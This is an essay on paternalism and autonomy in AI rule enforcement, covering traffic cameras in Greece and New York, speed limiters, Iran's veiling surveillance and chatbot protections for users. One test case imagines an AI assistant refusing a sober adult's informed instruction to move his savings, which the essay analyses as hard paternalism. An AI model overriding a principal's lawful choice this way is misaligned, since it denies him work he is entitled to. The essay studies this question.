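# Paternalism and Autonomy When AI Governs Citizens' Conduct

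## What counts as paternalism, and when does a machine govern conduct?

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, for that person's own good. Standard examples are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and doctors who withhold a bleak diagnosis to spare a patient distress. Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries about when such interference is justifiable, mostly with legislators, police officers, doctors and parents in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) now gives governments and companies another way to interfere. A single computer system can detect forbidden conduct, warn people against it, penalise them for it or make it impossible, and it can do this to millions of people at once.

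Not all of that is paternalism. Some systems protect other people, some protect users from themselves, and some keep conversation civil. People who judge rules by how well lives go tend to welcome effective enforcement, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Liberals in the tradition of the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill worry about what enforcement does to the people subject to it, and about who had the right to set it up. The two camps often fail to address each other's arguments because they have different systems in mind.

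### Three conditions

Most writers start from a definition by the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, he proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing (or omitting) Z when three conditions hold:

1. Interference: Z limits Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. No consent: Y has not agreed to it.
3. Benefit: X's only reason is a belief that Z will leave Y better off, or will otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

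A law that fines drivers for not wearing seat belts limits the liberty of a man who drives alone and finds the belt a nuisance. He never agreed to the law and would vote against it tomorrow. If lawmakers passed it only so that fewer drivers like him would die, it is paternalistic towards him. A small change in the facts can change that. If he asks a mechanic to fix his car so that it won't start until he buckles up, the restriction isn't paternalistic, because he has consented to it. Nor is a seat belt law paternalistic if lawmakers only want to stop unbelted back-seat passengers from crushing the people in front, because they are then protecting somebody other than the person who has to buckle up.

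Dworkin admits that the conditions are unclear in borderline cases. He describes a wife who hides her sleeping pills so that her potentially suicidal husband can't use them. She acts for his good and without his consent, but Dworkin leaves open whether she limits his liberty or autonomy. He also wonders whether the benefit condition is too strict, since legislatures rarely have just one motive. It is more workable to call a measure paternalistic to the extent that it aims at the good of the person it restricts, whatever its other aims.

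Dworkin requires only that consent be missing, and he points out that someone may neither consent nor refuse because he has no idea what is happening. Richard Arneson, another American philosopher, defines paternalism more narrowly in *Paternalism* (1998), requiring that the restriction go against the person's will. A program that quietly hides gambling sites from a man who never notices is paternalistic by Dworkin's definition but may not be by Arneson's. Dworkin's definition fits machines better because so much of what they do passes unnoticed.

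Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism also permits overriding informed, voluntary choices. The usual illustration, from Mill, is a person about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist who can't make him understand the danger may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about it. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him, but a hard paternalist may still stop him. Joel Feinberg, the American legal philosopher who did most to develop the distinction, thought the soft kind was not really paternalism.

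Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. A "weak" paternalist may force a driver who prefers safety to convenience to wear a seat belt, since the driver is only mistaken about how to get what he wants. A "strong" paternalist will also force a helmet on a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in his hair to a longer life. Despite the similar names, this distinction differs from the one between soft and hard paternalism, and it is relevant to any system that claims to serve its users' own goals.

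### Three purposes

Enforcement can protect others, protect people from themselves, or uphold morals and manners. Only protecting people from themselves is paternalism in the strict sense.

The best-known attempt to draw a boundary here is the harm principle from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. Mill thought a person's own good, physical or moral, was a reason to argue or plead with him, but never to compel him. He meant the principle to cover the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties, so a company that polices its users is not exempt merely because it is private.

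Later liberals revised Mill's principle while keeping its name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Limits of Law*, Feinberg added offence to others as a possible ground for coercion but kept Mill's ban on paternalism. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought Mill had carried that ban to fantastic lengths, and both Hart and Joseph Raz, an Oxford philosopher of law, allowed coercion to stop some people harming themselves. Mill, Feinberg, Hart and Raz all rejected legal moralism, the view that the immorality of an act is itself a reason to prohibit it. The English judge Patrick Devlin defended that view, though he thought privacy and liberty could often outweigh that reason.

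Legal moralism is easy to confuse with paternalism about a person's character. Dworkin's example is the barroom "sport" of dwarf tossing, where the participants are paid and wear helmets. A legislator might ban it because taking part corrupts the participants, which is a paternalistic reason, or simply because it is wrong, which is not.

Rules about manners are harder to classify. Mill conceded that some acts which injure only the person who does them become offences against others when done in public, and that society may then prohibit them. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey lists him as rejecting offence as a ground for coercion. The two are hard to reconcile, though Mill left the topic after a few lines because he considered it only indirectly connected with his subject. The same uncertainty applies to any machine that polices rudeness. Stopping an insult can protect the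 person it is aimed at, but swearing in a crowded room may breach a standard without hurting anybody in particular.

"Harm" can also be defined more or less broadly. Feinberg defines it as a setback to someone's interests caused by another person's wrongful act, while Raz counts anything that reduces a person's prospects. With a broad enough definition, people can present almost any rule as protecting others.

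Confusing protecting people from themselves with protecting them from others leads to bad arguments both for and against machine governance. Proving that no state may ever protect a competent adult from himself would not count against a machine that stops assaults, and showing that such a machine is acceptable would not show that it may also supervise people's drinking.

A rule can be paternalistic toward people other than those it directly restricts. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers who accept the risk. A law that required a chatbot company to withhold risky but lawful advice from adults would likewise be paternalistic toward its users, even though the legal duty would fall on the company.

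### Four means

There are also four broad ways to change what people do, the weakest of which is to inform them. A warning label on a cigarette packet leaves the smoker as free as before. Dworkin does not count it as interference, so it isn't paternalism by his definition, even if the motive is kind.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define nudging as arranging a choice so that people's behaviour shifts predictably while every option stays open and the financial incentives barely change. Examples include putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria and enrolling staff in a pension unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein call their programme "libertarian paternalism". Dworkin replies that "benevolence" could replace "paternalism" in that name with little loss, since many nudges interfere with nobody. He takes the worry about hidden nudges more seriously, and suggests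 that a nudge may limit autonomy if the person would reject the influence on noticing it and the nudge would then stop working.

Punishing people after the fact leaves them able to act but gives them a reason not to. Taxes are similar. Mill argued that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to get differs only in degree from banning it, because the tax prohibits drinking for those who can't afford the new price and penalizes it for those who can.

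Preventing by design makes the forbidden act impossible. The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls its regulatory use "technological management". *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) places regulatory technologies on a spectrum. At the soft end, cameras and identity checks make breaches of a rule more likely to be detected, but people can still break it. At the hard end, the technology removes the practical option of breaking the rule, and the question becomes what people can do rather than what they ought to do.

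American regulators once wanted cars to have an interlock, a device that would keep the car from moving unless the occupants had buckled up. The Department of Transportation estimated that it would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Congress turned against it anyway in 1974, and Brownsword quotes two historians who attribute the defeat to a feeling that the private car was a private space. A fine for driving unbelted serves the same purpose by different means, and people who accept the fine may still object to a car that will not move.

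We also can't infer much about a regulator's purpose from the means it uses. Brownsword expects regulators to use technological management for crime control in some cases and for health, safety or the environment in others (*In the year 2061*, 2015).

William Lucy, a legal philosopher at Durham, explains in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* (2024) why many lawyers think prevention differs in kind from even a strict rule. He argues that law works by telling people the standard and the consequences of breaching it, which presupposes that they can understand a rule, think about it and control what they do. A locked gate doesn't depend on these abilities, so it works just as well on someone who can't read a sign forbidding entry.

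The ranking from informing to preventing is based on how much of the choice remains with the person, not on how much he suffers. A ticket barrier is a form of prevention, but it is a lighter burden than ten years in prison.

### What a machine changes

People have long used objects to control one another, and Lucy mentions fences, safes and pyramids. But a fence blocks everyone, whatever they are doing. A machine governs conduct, in the sense used here, when it applies a standard to what a particular person is doing, with consequences for that person, and no official decides the case. A camera that sends pictures to a police officer is the officer's tool, but it governs conduct if it issues the fine itself.

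The most obvious change is that machines can detect far more offences. A patrol car catches a few speeding drivers, whereas a network of cameras can record nearly all of them. Existing fines may then be far too high if legislators set them on the assumption that most offenders would get away. Mill approved of one early form of systematic recording. He thought the state could make sellers of poison write down the buyer's name, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose, since this hardly hindered honest buyers and made it much harder to misuse the poison undetected. Connected cars, phones and household devices make a similar register of ordinary life technically feasible, but Mill was considering one dangerous article, and it is far from clear that his argument would justify such a register.

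Machines are also fast. They can warn a driver as he drifts out of his lane, whereas a leaflet might have warned him a year earlier. They can impose a penalty within seconds when it once took weeks. If a system can recognise an offence while it is still under way, its operator can also interrupt it, so regulators are tempted to move from punishing offences to preventing them.

A machine can also tailor its interventions to each person. Legal rules mostly apply to everyone alike, though Mill allowed a special restriction on a man convicted of drunken violence, making it an offence for him to get drunk again. A machine can base restrictions on a prediction instead of a conviction. It can tailor gentler means too. An app can arrange options differently for each user, whereas a cafeteria shows every diner the same shelf. Sunstein's "Choice Engine", an AI system that steers people towards what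 they would choose if informed and unbiased, depends on this kind of tailoring.

Finally, a machine leaves less discretion at the point of enforcement. A constable can wave on a man who is racing his wife to hospital, but a speed limiter can't unless its designer provided for such emergencies. The same rigidity also prevents enforcement from being swayed by a constable's prejudices or favours to friends. Some of the discretion moves to whoever writes the standard and sets the thresholds, often a private company. Machine enforcement is not always rigid, however. Lucy draws on the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, who describes networks of data-driven programs that reach their goals in ways their programmers could not foresee, and that adapt people's surroundings without their noticing. People under such a system may have no officer who can make an exception and no rule they could have looked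 up.

### Autonomy, dignity, welfare and the right to rule

Autonomy means governing one's life by reasons and values one accepts as one's own. Raz adds that autonomy requires an adequate range of valuable options, the mental capacities to choose among them, and enough independence from other people. Some writers treat autonomy as an ideal that people reach to different degrees, while others treat it as a right that every competent adult holds equally. A machine could conceivably bring people closer to the ideal while infringing the right.

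To have dignity is to be someone whom others should address and respect as a responsible agent. Accounts of its basis differ. Followers of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, ground it in rational agency, and many of them conclude that overriding an adult's decision, however foolish, fails to respect him even if it leaves him better off.

Welfarism is the view that we should judge rules and institutions by how well people's lives go. It leaves open whether a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Welfarism doesn't automatically favour interference. Mill, for example, was a utilitarian who based his case for liberty on long-run happiness rather than abstract right.

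Legitimacy is the right to rule, which is different from ruling well. A usurper may run the courts and sewers better than the government he overthrew and still lack that right. Elections do not settle every question about the limits of the right to rule because, as Mill observed, democratic self-government is in practice the government "of each by all the rest".

### Four test cases

Four imagined systems cover most of the ground.

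| Case | What the machine does | Purpose | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder blocker | Detects an attempt to kill and stops it | Protecting others | Prevention by design |
| Speed-limiting car | Will not exceed the legal limit | Protecting others and the driver | Prevention by design |
| Insult rewriter | Replaces abusive wording before a message arrives | Manners, and protecting the recipient | Prevention by design |
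| Overruling assistant | Refuses an adult's instruction for his own good | Protecting him from himself | Prevention by design |

The murder blocker is a narrower version of the God Machine, which the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined as a computer that reads minds and stops gravely immoral acts before anyone commits them. The blocker is not paternalistic so long as its builders want to save the victim, but the same machine would be paternalistic if they wanted to save the killer from corrupting himself.

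Brownsword reported in 2019 on a European Union proposal to fit all new cars with devices that keep them within speed limits. Such a device has a mixed purpose. On a busy street it mainly protects pedestrians and other drivers, but on an empty road at night, with only the driver in the car, it mainly protects the driver from himself.

Small design choices determine how to classify the insult rewriter. If the service suggests a milder phrase and the sender can ignore it, that is a nudge. In the version considered here, the sender has no such option. When he types an insult, the service replaces it with polite words he did not choose and sends them under his name, whereas an ordinary filter would only block the message.

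An AI assistant manages a man's money. He tells it to put his savings into a venture that will probably fail. He has read the figures, he is sober, and nobody is pressuring him. If the assistant refuses to make the transfer and he has no other way to make it in time, this is hard paternalism. If it only holds the payment until he confirms that he understands the risk, the paternalism is soft. The case is more difficult to classify if the man himself turned on the safeguard a year earlier and now wants it off. Whether he has consented depends on which of his two decisions counts, and Dworkin's conditions do not determine which one does.

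## How do AI systems already enforce rules of conduct, and how well?

Most people encounter AI enforcement of rules through traffic cameras. Older cameras each record one fact, such as a car's speed or whether it crossed the line on red. Newer ones also use image recognition to detect a phone in a driver's hand or an unfastened seat belt. Greece began fining drivers with a small network of these newer cameras in March 2026, and its ministries have published enough figures for an outsider to follow a case from detection to appeal.

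### From the roadside to the appeal

When a driver holding a phone crosses an Athens junction with a traffic camera, software reads the car's number plate and records its make, model and colour. It then assigns the event to one of eight kinds of offence, ranging from speeding to tampering with a number plate, listed in a law the Greek parliament passed in December 2025. The software must also blur passengers, pedestrians and cars not involved in the offence.

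The pictures go to the traffic police, where an officer decides whether an offence took place. If so, the officer traces the car's owner through vehicle and tax registers, and the system delivers a ticket to the owner's account on the government's online portal. Owners without an account get it through their local police station. The Ministry of Citizen Protection says in *Road Safety* (2026) that checking a case takes one or two working days and delivery is then immediate. Under the old paper system, delivery took from a month to five years. The owner can look at the evidence and object, online or in person. Drivers have 13 days to object, according to the minister of digital governance, Dimitris Papastergiou, cited in SlashGear's *This AI Traffic Camera Dished Out Over 1,000 Tickets*.

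An officer decides every case, so the Greek camera is the officer's tool and does not govern conduct in the sense defined earlier. The Ministry of Citizen Protection (2026) assured parliament in June that the system cannot technically issue a ticket without an officer. The protection this gives depends on how good the camera's flags are and how carefully officers review them.

A number plate identifies a car, but not the person who broke a rule in it. Greek police want a central register of hired and leased cars so that they can charge the person at the wheel. The problem is harder in Western Australia, where drivers are liable for their passengers' seat belts. BGR's *AI Traffic Cameras Are Watching Your Every Move* describes a father who got a ticket after his child, playing with a belt in the back seat, let it slip off for a moment. Another driver got four tickets because a neurodivergent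 client kept looping the belt on and off a shoulder. When the passenger is a competent adult, fining the driver is impure paternalism, like the ban on making cigarettes. A police officer who stopped either car could have heard the driver's explanation before deciding whether to write a ticket, whereas a driver caught by a camera has to explain afterwards, in an appeal.

After a camera records an offence, officials may also use the number plate to check whether the car has insurance, a valid roadworthiness test and paid road tax, according to *Ticketing from the Artificial Intelligence Cameras Has Begun* (Ministry of Digital Governance and Artificial Intelligence, 2026), published when the first 130 fines went out. By July, 75 of the offences police had confirmed through the cameras concerned expired or withdrawn driving licences.

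### Flags, tickets and mistakes

By 22 July 2026 the police had received 60,999 recordings from two networks, the fixed AI cameras and a set of cameras on buses that watch for cars in bus lanes. The Ministry of Citizen Protection's figures show very different results for the two. (Its layout leaves some doubt about which network the objection rates belong to; the table follows the order in which they appear.)

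| | Fixed AI cameras | Bus cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings received | 58,777 | 2,222 |
| Recordings checked | 34,292 | 2,111 |
| Tickets issued | 4,418 | 1,421 |
| Tickets as a share of recordings checked | 13% | 67% |
| Objections as a share of tickets | 28% | 10% |
| Objections accepted | 28% | 54% |

Only about one in eight of the fixed cameras' checked recordings led to a ticket. In June, LiFO's *"Smart Cameras"* (2026) had already reported complaints of failure rates as high as 90%. Papastergiou, the minister, rejected that figure on television. According to To Manifesto, he said police had issued 2,453 tickets and accepted just 52 of the 420 objections from drivers. Only 17 of those 52 involved technical faults, which is 0.7% of tickets. Both sides could be roughly right, because the critics were counting everything the cameras flagged, while the minister was counting only the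 tickets issued after police had rejected most of the recordings.

If an officer is directing traffic at a junction and nobody switches off the red-light camera, it will keep sending pictures of cars crossing on red, and the reviewing officer will discard them. In one sense the camera has not failed, because the cars did cross on red. But the law allows drivers to cross on red when an officer directs them to, and the camera has no information about whether that happened.

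The ministry's list of reasons for 21,073 rejections shows how common this is. A third involved cars that had only just touched the line, and 22% involved pictures that were too dark or unclear. Another 38% involved either emergency and state vehicles or traffic under an officer's direction. (The list swaps the explanations for those last two reasons, so only their sum is reliable.) There were also recognition errors. The ministry told parliament that the software had classified a vaping device as a phone and flagged an empty seat for an unfastened belt.

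Police are considering a list of exempt vehicles and a way to suspend cameras while an officer directs traffic. Both would help, but only with exceptions that someone has anticipated. The ministry classed 28 rejections as cases of avoiding an accident, and it's hard to see how a list could cover those drivers.

Reviewing officers also make mistakes. If the July rates apply to all objections, police have withdrawn about 350 of the 4,418 tickets from the fixed cameras, or roughly 8%. In June the figure for both networks together was 2.1%, according to a police statement in To Manifesto (2026), though many objections may still have been pending. Neither percentage measures error very well. Police accepted some objections because the driver had a medical problem, even though the camera and the reviewing officer had judged the picture correctly. Other errors go uncounted because some people pay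 a wrong fine rather than take the trouble to contest it.

We should also treat the official totals with some caution. The ministry reported 7,900 confirmed offences up to 3 June but only 6,526 up to 22 July, and a running total can't fall unless someone has changed the way of counting. Press reports of what cameras have "recorded" are even less reliable. To Vima's *AI Traffic Cameras Deliver Early Results in Attica Pilot* reports that a single camera on Syngrou Avenue recorded more than 1,000 cases of phone use and unfastened belts during a four-day trial in December 2025. In almost four months of actual ticketing, police confirmed 73 phone offences across the whole network. Drivers may have changed their habits, and many recordings were still waiting for an officer to review them, but such a large gap suggests that much of the early count would not have been confirmed.

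### Why accurate cameras flag innocent people

Even a camera that rarely errs can flag many innocent drivers, because most of the drivers it photographs are innocent. In a hypothetical example, 1,000,000 drivers pass a camera and 1% of them, or 10,000, are using a phone. The camera correctly flags 99% of those drivers (9,900) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 990,000 (4,950). A third of the flags are therefore wrong, although the camera misclassified only about one driver in 200.

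In general, let *p* be the share of drivers who offend, *s* the share of offenders the camera catches, and *f* the share of innocent drivers it wrongly flags. Then:

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*f* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The share of flags that are wrong therefore rises when cameras succeed in deterring offenders. Suppose they deter nine offenders in ten, so that *p* falls to 0.1%. The same camera now makes 990 correct flags and 4,995 wrong ones. About five flags in six are wrong, even though the camera's error rates haven't changed.

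Human review is the obvious remedy. If officers in the first example reject 90% of the wrong flags and mistakenly reject 10% of the correct ones, they issue 8,910 deserved tickets and 495 undeserved ones, so about 5% of tickets are wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for a small fine with an easy appeal, but much less so for the immediate loss of a licence, which SlashGear mentions as a possibility in extreme cases in Greece.

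The risk to any one person also builds up. A careful driver who commutes past the camera 250 times a year, with a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged each time, has a 71% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that year. This assumes the errors are independent of each other, which they often aren't, as was the case for drivers in New York.

### The wrong tickets in New York

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's buses, has fitted many of them with cameras that detect vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops. The system wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two routes, the M79 and the Bx35. NBC New York reported the MTA's explanation in *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of the vehicles were in legal parking spaces that interrupt the bus lane on the M79 route and were missing from the system's map.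 Both routes were also still in a warning phase, so even drivers who had blocked the lane should have received only a warning.

George Han got about ten tickets, three of them on a single day, although he had parked legally every time. New York City's report on its bus lane cameras describes fines that rise from $50 for a first offence to $250 for the fifth and each later one within a year. On that scale, ten tickets within a year would come to $2,000. An officer might misread a kerb once, but a wrong map produces the same mistake whenever a bus goes by, and the driver then faces the higher fines for repeat offenders.

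The city's transport department says a person reviews every one of the more than 40,000 violations that its automated cameras detect each day. It declined to explain how reviewers had missed hundreds of bad tickets, or how many reviewers it employs. At least one driver's ticket included a photograph that showed him parked in a legal space. A plausible explanation is that reviewers were checking whether the picture showed a parked car and a readable plate, and relied on the same faulty map as the cameras for the location of the bus lane. That kind of review can catch poor images but not a mistake that the reviewer and the machine share.

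The MTA cancelled all 3,800 tickets, refunded the drivers who had paid and had the software corrected. The known errors make up less than 1% of the more than 530,000 violations since 2019. The critics still have a point, because the failure came at the start of enforcement on new routes, during the phase that the MTA had set aside for finding faults.

Review can also err in drivers' favour. City auditors sampled speed camera cases that a contractor, Verra, had rejected and found mistakes in 11.7% of the rejections. Jalopnik's *Over 40 Percent Of NYC Speed Camera Tickets Get Thrown Out* gives the example of a speeding driver who avoided a penalty because the car was straddling two lanes.

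Greece may soon find out whether police can keep reviewing recordings carefully as the number of cameras grows. Eight fixed cameras have sent in some 63 recordings each per day, and by late July officers had not yet got to 40% of all recordings. The government plans to install about 1,000 more cameras. If each sent in as many recordings, police would receive some 63,000 a day. The Ministry of Citizen Protection estimates that one officer can now process up to 48 violations in a shift, compared with 10 to 14 on paper. At that rate, police would need around 1,300 officers working on the recordings every day. The true number would surely be lower, since the pilot cameras stand at especially dangerous spots and rejecting a blurred picture is quicker than issuing a ticket. Even so, officers would likely come under pressure to review faster or to review less.

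All of this concerns fairly precise rules. Violations are harder to recognise when the standard is vaguer. For example, one London council wants AI cameras to flag "aggressive" behaviour, according to documents obtained by Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group.

### Do cameras make roads safer?

The main justification for tolerating wrong tickets is fewer deaths and injuries. The MTA claims that on bus routes with automated enforcement, collisions fell by 20% and buses run 5% faster on average (*Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, Jan 9*). Those are the operator's own figures, and they mean little without a comparison to similar routes that had no cameras.

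New York's speed cameras have had a weak outside check. In *Comptroller Lander's Audit Finds Speed Cameras Reduce Speeding, Crashes*, the city comptroller reported that only eight of 45 sampled crashes had happened near a camera, and took this as a sign that cameras reduce crashes close by. That follows only if more than eight would have happened there without the cameras. If a tenth of the city's dangerous driving takes place near cameras, one would expect only four or five of the 45 crashes there.

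Simply comparing crashes before and after cameras are installed can overstate their effect. Authorities tend to install cameras where there has recently been a run of bad crashes, and after an unusually bad run the numbers would probably fall anyway. Better studies also track similar places without cameras over the same years. Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths*, reviewed 35 studies, none of them a randomised trial. All 28 that counted crashes found fewer near cameras, in most cases by 14% to 25%. The reviewers rated the studies as moderate quality at best, but so many results in the same direction make it likely that speed cameras prevent crashes, though how many is much less certain.

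Red-light cameras have a poorer record. After a 2010 referendum forced Houston to remove its cameras, Gallagher and Fisher (2020) studied the effects in *Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks*. They found that the cameras had reduced side-on collisions but increased other kinds, and found no evidence of a fall in crashes or injuries overall. Other collisions probably increased because drivers who fear a ticket brake hard at a yellow light, and the car behind runs into them.

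That matters for Greece, where running a red light accounts for 41% of the offences that police have confirmed through the cameras but only 4% of the fatal crashes whose cause they have established. Driver distraction accounts for 14% of those crashes, but phone use makes up only 1% of the confirmed camera offences. Greek road deaths fell by 14.5% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but that fall can't be attributed to the few cameras around Athens. Deaths had already fallen from 662 in 2024 to 522 in 2025, before any tickets went out, and police have also carried out far more breath tests.

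There is less evidence on phone and seat belt cameras than on speed cameras. The case for them is reasonable, since phones distract drivers and seat belts save lives, but the Greek figures only measure how many people the cameras catch.

### A car that warns and then gives way

In 2019, Brownsword described a proposal for devices that keep cars within speed limits. The European Union has since made such devices law, in a milder form than his description suggests. Regulation 2019/2144 has required "intelligent speed assistance" in new models since July 2022 and in every new car since July 2024. The device gets the limit from road signs, map data or both. When the driver exceeds it, the car may sound a warning, vibrate, push the accelerator back against the driver's foot or gently reduce speed.

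The driver can override all of this by pressing harder on the pedal. She can also switch the device off, though it comes back on the next time she starts the car. She is not fined for doing either. The device is therefore closer to a nudge than to the speed-limiting car from the test cases, though anyone who wants it off has to make a small effort each day.

Enforcement is less effective when people can override it, and researchers have tried to estimate by how much. Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, predicted that a simple speed limiter that no British driver could override would prevent 20% of injury crashes and 37% of fatal ones. In later field trials, Lai and Carsten (2012) gave drivers a limiter that they could override. Drivers kept to the speed limit more often, but they tended to override the device on the roads where it was most needed, and those who stood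 to benefit most from it overrode it most (*What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver?*).

Both results predate the European rule, and the estimated reduction in crashes comes from a model rather than from crash counts. Cars with the compulsory device are still a minority on European roads, so its effect on deaths will take years to appear. Misread signs could reduce that effect further, because a driver who is warned several times a day about the speed limit of a parallel side road has good reason to switch the device off every time they start the car.

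If the predictions are even roughly right, a welfarist has a serious case for a firm limiter. Because a limiter also protects other people, a supporter of the harm principle can't simply dismiss that case as paternalism. But a firm limiter disadvantages drivers who need to exceed the limit briefly to get out of danger, and anyone in a car that has misread the sign.

### Compulsory veiling in Iran

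Better recognition software could not fix what is wrong with Iran's enforcement of compulsory veiling. In a March 2025 report to the Human Rights Council, the United Nations Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran described Nazer, a police app through which officers and vetted members of the public can report a woman without a headscarf in a vehicle. The user enters the place, time and number plate, and the vehicle's registered owner gets a text message warning that police may impound the vehicle if the offence recurs. The authorities have extended the app to cover women in taxis, ambulances and public transport.

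The mission also described drones that watch for unveiled women in Tehran and southern Iran, and facial recognition software at the entrance to Tehran's Amirkabir University. Here too, the license plate identifies the car's owner, who may be the woman's husband, her father or a taxi driver. This is mostly a nuisance in traffic law, where owners can appeal, but it helps the Iranian state by giving men a financial reason to police the women in their cars.

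Parliament had passed a harsher veiling law, but the authorities suspended it in December 2024, shortly before it was due to take effect. Surveillance continued under the older rules. Many women still appeared in public without a headscarf, even though they risked being detained or losing their car or university place.

None of Mill's successors mentioned earlier could defend punishing women for uncovered hair. A woman's uncovered hair harms nobody in Feinberg's sense, and Raz's broader definition of harm doesn't help either, since the penalty is what narrows her prospects. Only a legal moralist, or someone prepared to treat a bare head in public as an offence against others, could try to defend it. For everyone else, greater accuracy makes the system worse, because a correct flag punishes a woman for something she was entitled to do, whereas a wrong one annoys someone the rule did not cover.

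### Protecting chatbot users

Traffic cameras mostly enforce rules that protect other people as well as the driver. Chatbot restrictions are more often paternalistic and leave less to human officials. When software decides during a conversation that a user is too young for an answer, it governs that user's conduct directly.

Companies first have to find out who is a child. Children can easily enter a false date of birth, while asking everyone for an identity document is intrusive and keeps out people who have none. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software in ChatGPT that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the hours the person is active and how they use the service. When the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the version for teenagers, which has stricter limits on topics such as self-harm and sexual role play. An adult wrongly given this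 version can verify their age by sending a selfie to an outside company.

Most ChatGPT users are adults, so, as with the cameras, even a small error rate puts many of them under teenage rules. OpenAI's choice to err on the side of caution adds to the number. The restrictions are soft paternalism when applied to a 15-year-old, on the assumption that many of a teenager's choices are not yet fully informed. They become hard paternalism, though nobody intended that, when the software mistakes a 40-year-old for a teenager. He can correct the mistake quickly, but he has to submit a picture of his face.

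Developers' written rules tend to favour adult users' autonomy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that the company wants to treat adults as adults, while putting safety ahead of freedom and privacy for teenagers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a "constitution" for them in January 2026. It says that when a user wants help with something legal that endangers only himself, Claude should weigh his welfare against his autonomy and generally favour autonomy. That would count against the assistant in the test case that refuses to transfer a sober man's savings. Rules like these describe what a company is training its models to do, but they don't show how often the models do it, and the company can rewrite them whenever it likes.

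China regulates human-like AI services by law, under rules in force since 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 that covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to make clear that the user is talking to a machine and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to watch for signs of extreme emotion or dependence and intervene when they found them. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and a staff member would have to take over any conversation in which a user spoke of suicide.

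Just before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing such products. A company that must monitor millions of emotional conversations may well decide that offering none is cheaper and safer. Adults who were content with their AI companions then lose them too, and they can't get them back by changing a setting or appealing to an official.

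Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) are mostly philosophers and computer scientists at Chinese universities, and one works at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. In *Situating Vulnerability*, they argue against both of the usual ways of protecting users. The first is uniform restriction, under which a service refuses sensitive topics or drops all emotional language for everybody. They point to evidence that companion chatbots have supported isolated people, and in some documented cases eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. Blanket rules remove that support and may also miss the harm, which usually builds up over weeks rather than in any one sentence, as small affirmations strengthen a delusion or human company comes to seem like too much effort. Users who lose a regulated companion may also move to an unregulated one.

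Their second objection is to protecting people by group, with special rules for minors, the elderly or people with a diagnosis. They argue that no list of groups is complete and that the groups overlap. They imagine a woman of 78 who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for her husband, and ask which group's rules should apply to her. Applying the strictest would restrict her more with each added misfortune. People also move in and out of vulnerability. Someone who was fine in January may not be in March, after a divorce or a lost job. Worst of all, in their view, a label lets others override the person's own account of what she needs.

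One proposal is for a service to respond to the situation evident in the conversation and drop its assessment once that situation has passed. A man who insists his neighbours are poisoning him would get careful answers whether or not he has a diagnosis. The proposal makes an exception for children because their expectations of relationships may be forming without any sign of it in the conversation, which leaves age as the only clue.

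This respects adults more than a list does, and it is closer to soft paternalism because it interferes only when there are signs that a particular choice may not be informed or free. A service can apply a list after a single check, but to respond to situations it has to read everything its users write for signs of distress, dependence or pressure. The base rate problem also applies here. Most people who write despairing messages at midnight are not in danger, and the software will often be wrong about which ones are.

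### Compliance and room to refuse

Operators tend to measure compliance by counting repeat offenders. New York's MTA cites as a success that only about 10% of violators get more than one ticket. Some of the other 90% have no doubt learned to keep out of bus lanes. Others were visitors, or drivers who rarely pass a bus with a camera and would never have received a second ticket anyway. A few may still drive in bus lanes but have learned to evade the cameras. New York's comptroller estimated that illegally obscured number plates cost the city about $100 million a year in speed camera fines.

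The systems also differ in what happens to people who choose not to comply, and this has little to do with the systems' accuracy. A European driver can press the accelerator without further consequence, while a Greek driver who runs a red light has to pay a fine. An Iranian woman can go unveiled, but she may lose her car or her liberty, and with penalties that severe it would be misleading to say that the choice is still hers. A Chinese user whose AI companion has been switched off cannot choose to disregard the rule.

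Greek police accepted some objections from drivers who had faced a medical problem on the road. Those drivers could break the rule and explain afterwards only because the camera penalises offences but does not prevent them.

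## Is a person less free if a machine makes serious crimes impossible?

Drivers sometimes have good reasons to break traffic rules, so they clearly lose something when a machine prevents an offence instead of punishing it. It is much less obvious what anybody loses by being unable to commit murder. Most of the philosophical argument about this concerns the God Machine, which Savulescu and Persson (2012) introduced in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* to defend moral enhancement against the charge that it would destroy freedom.

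### How the God Machine works

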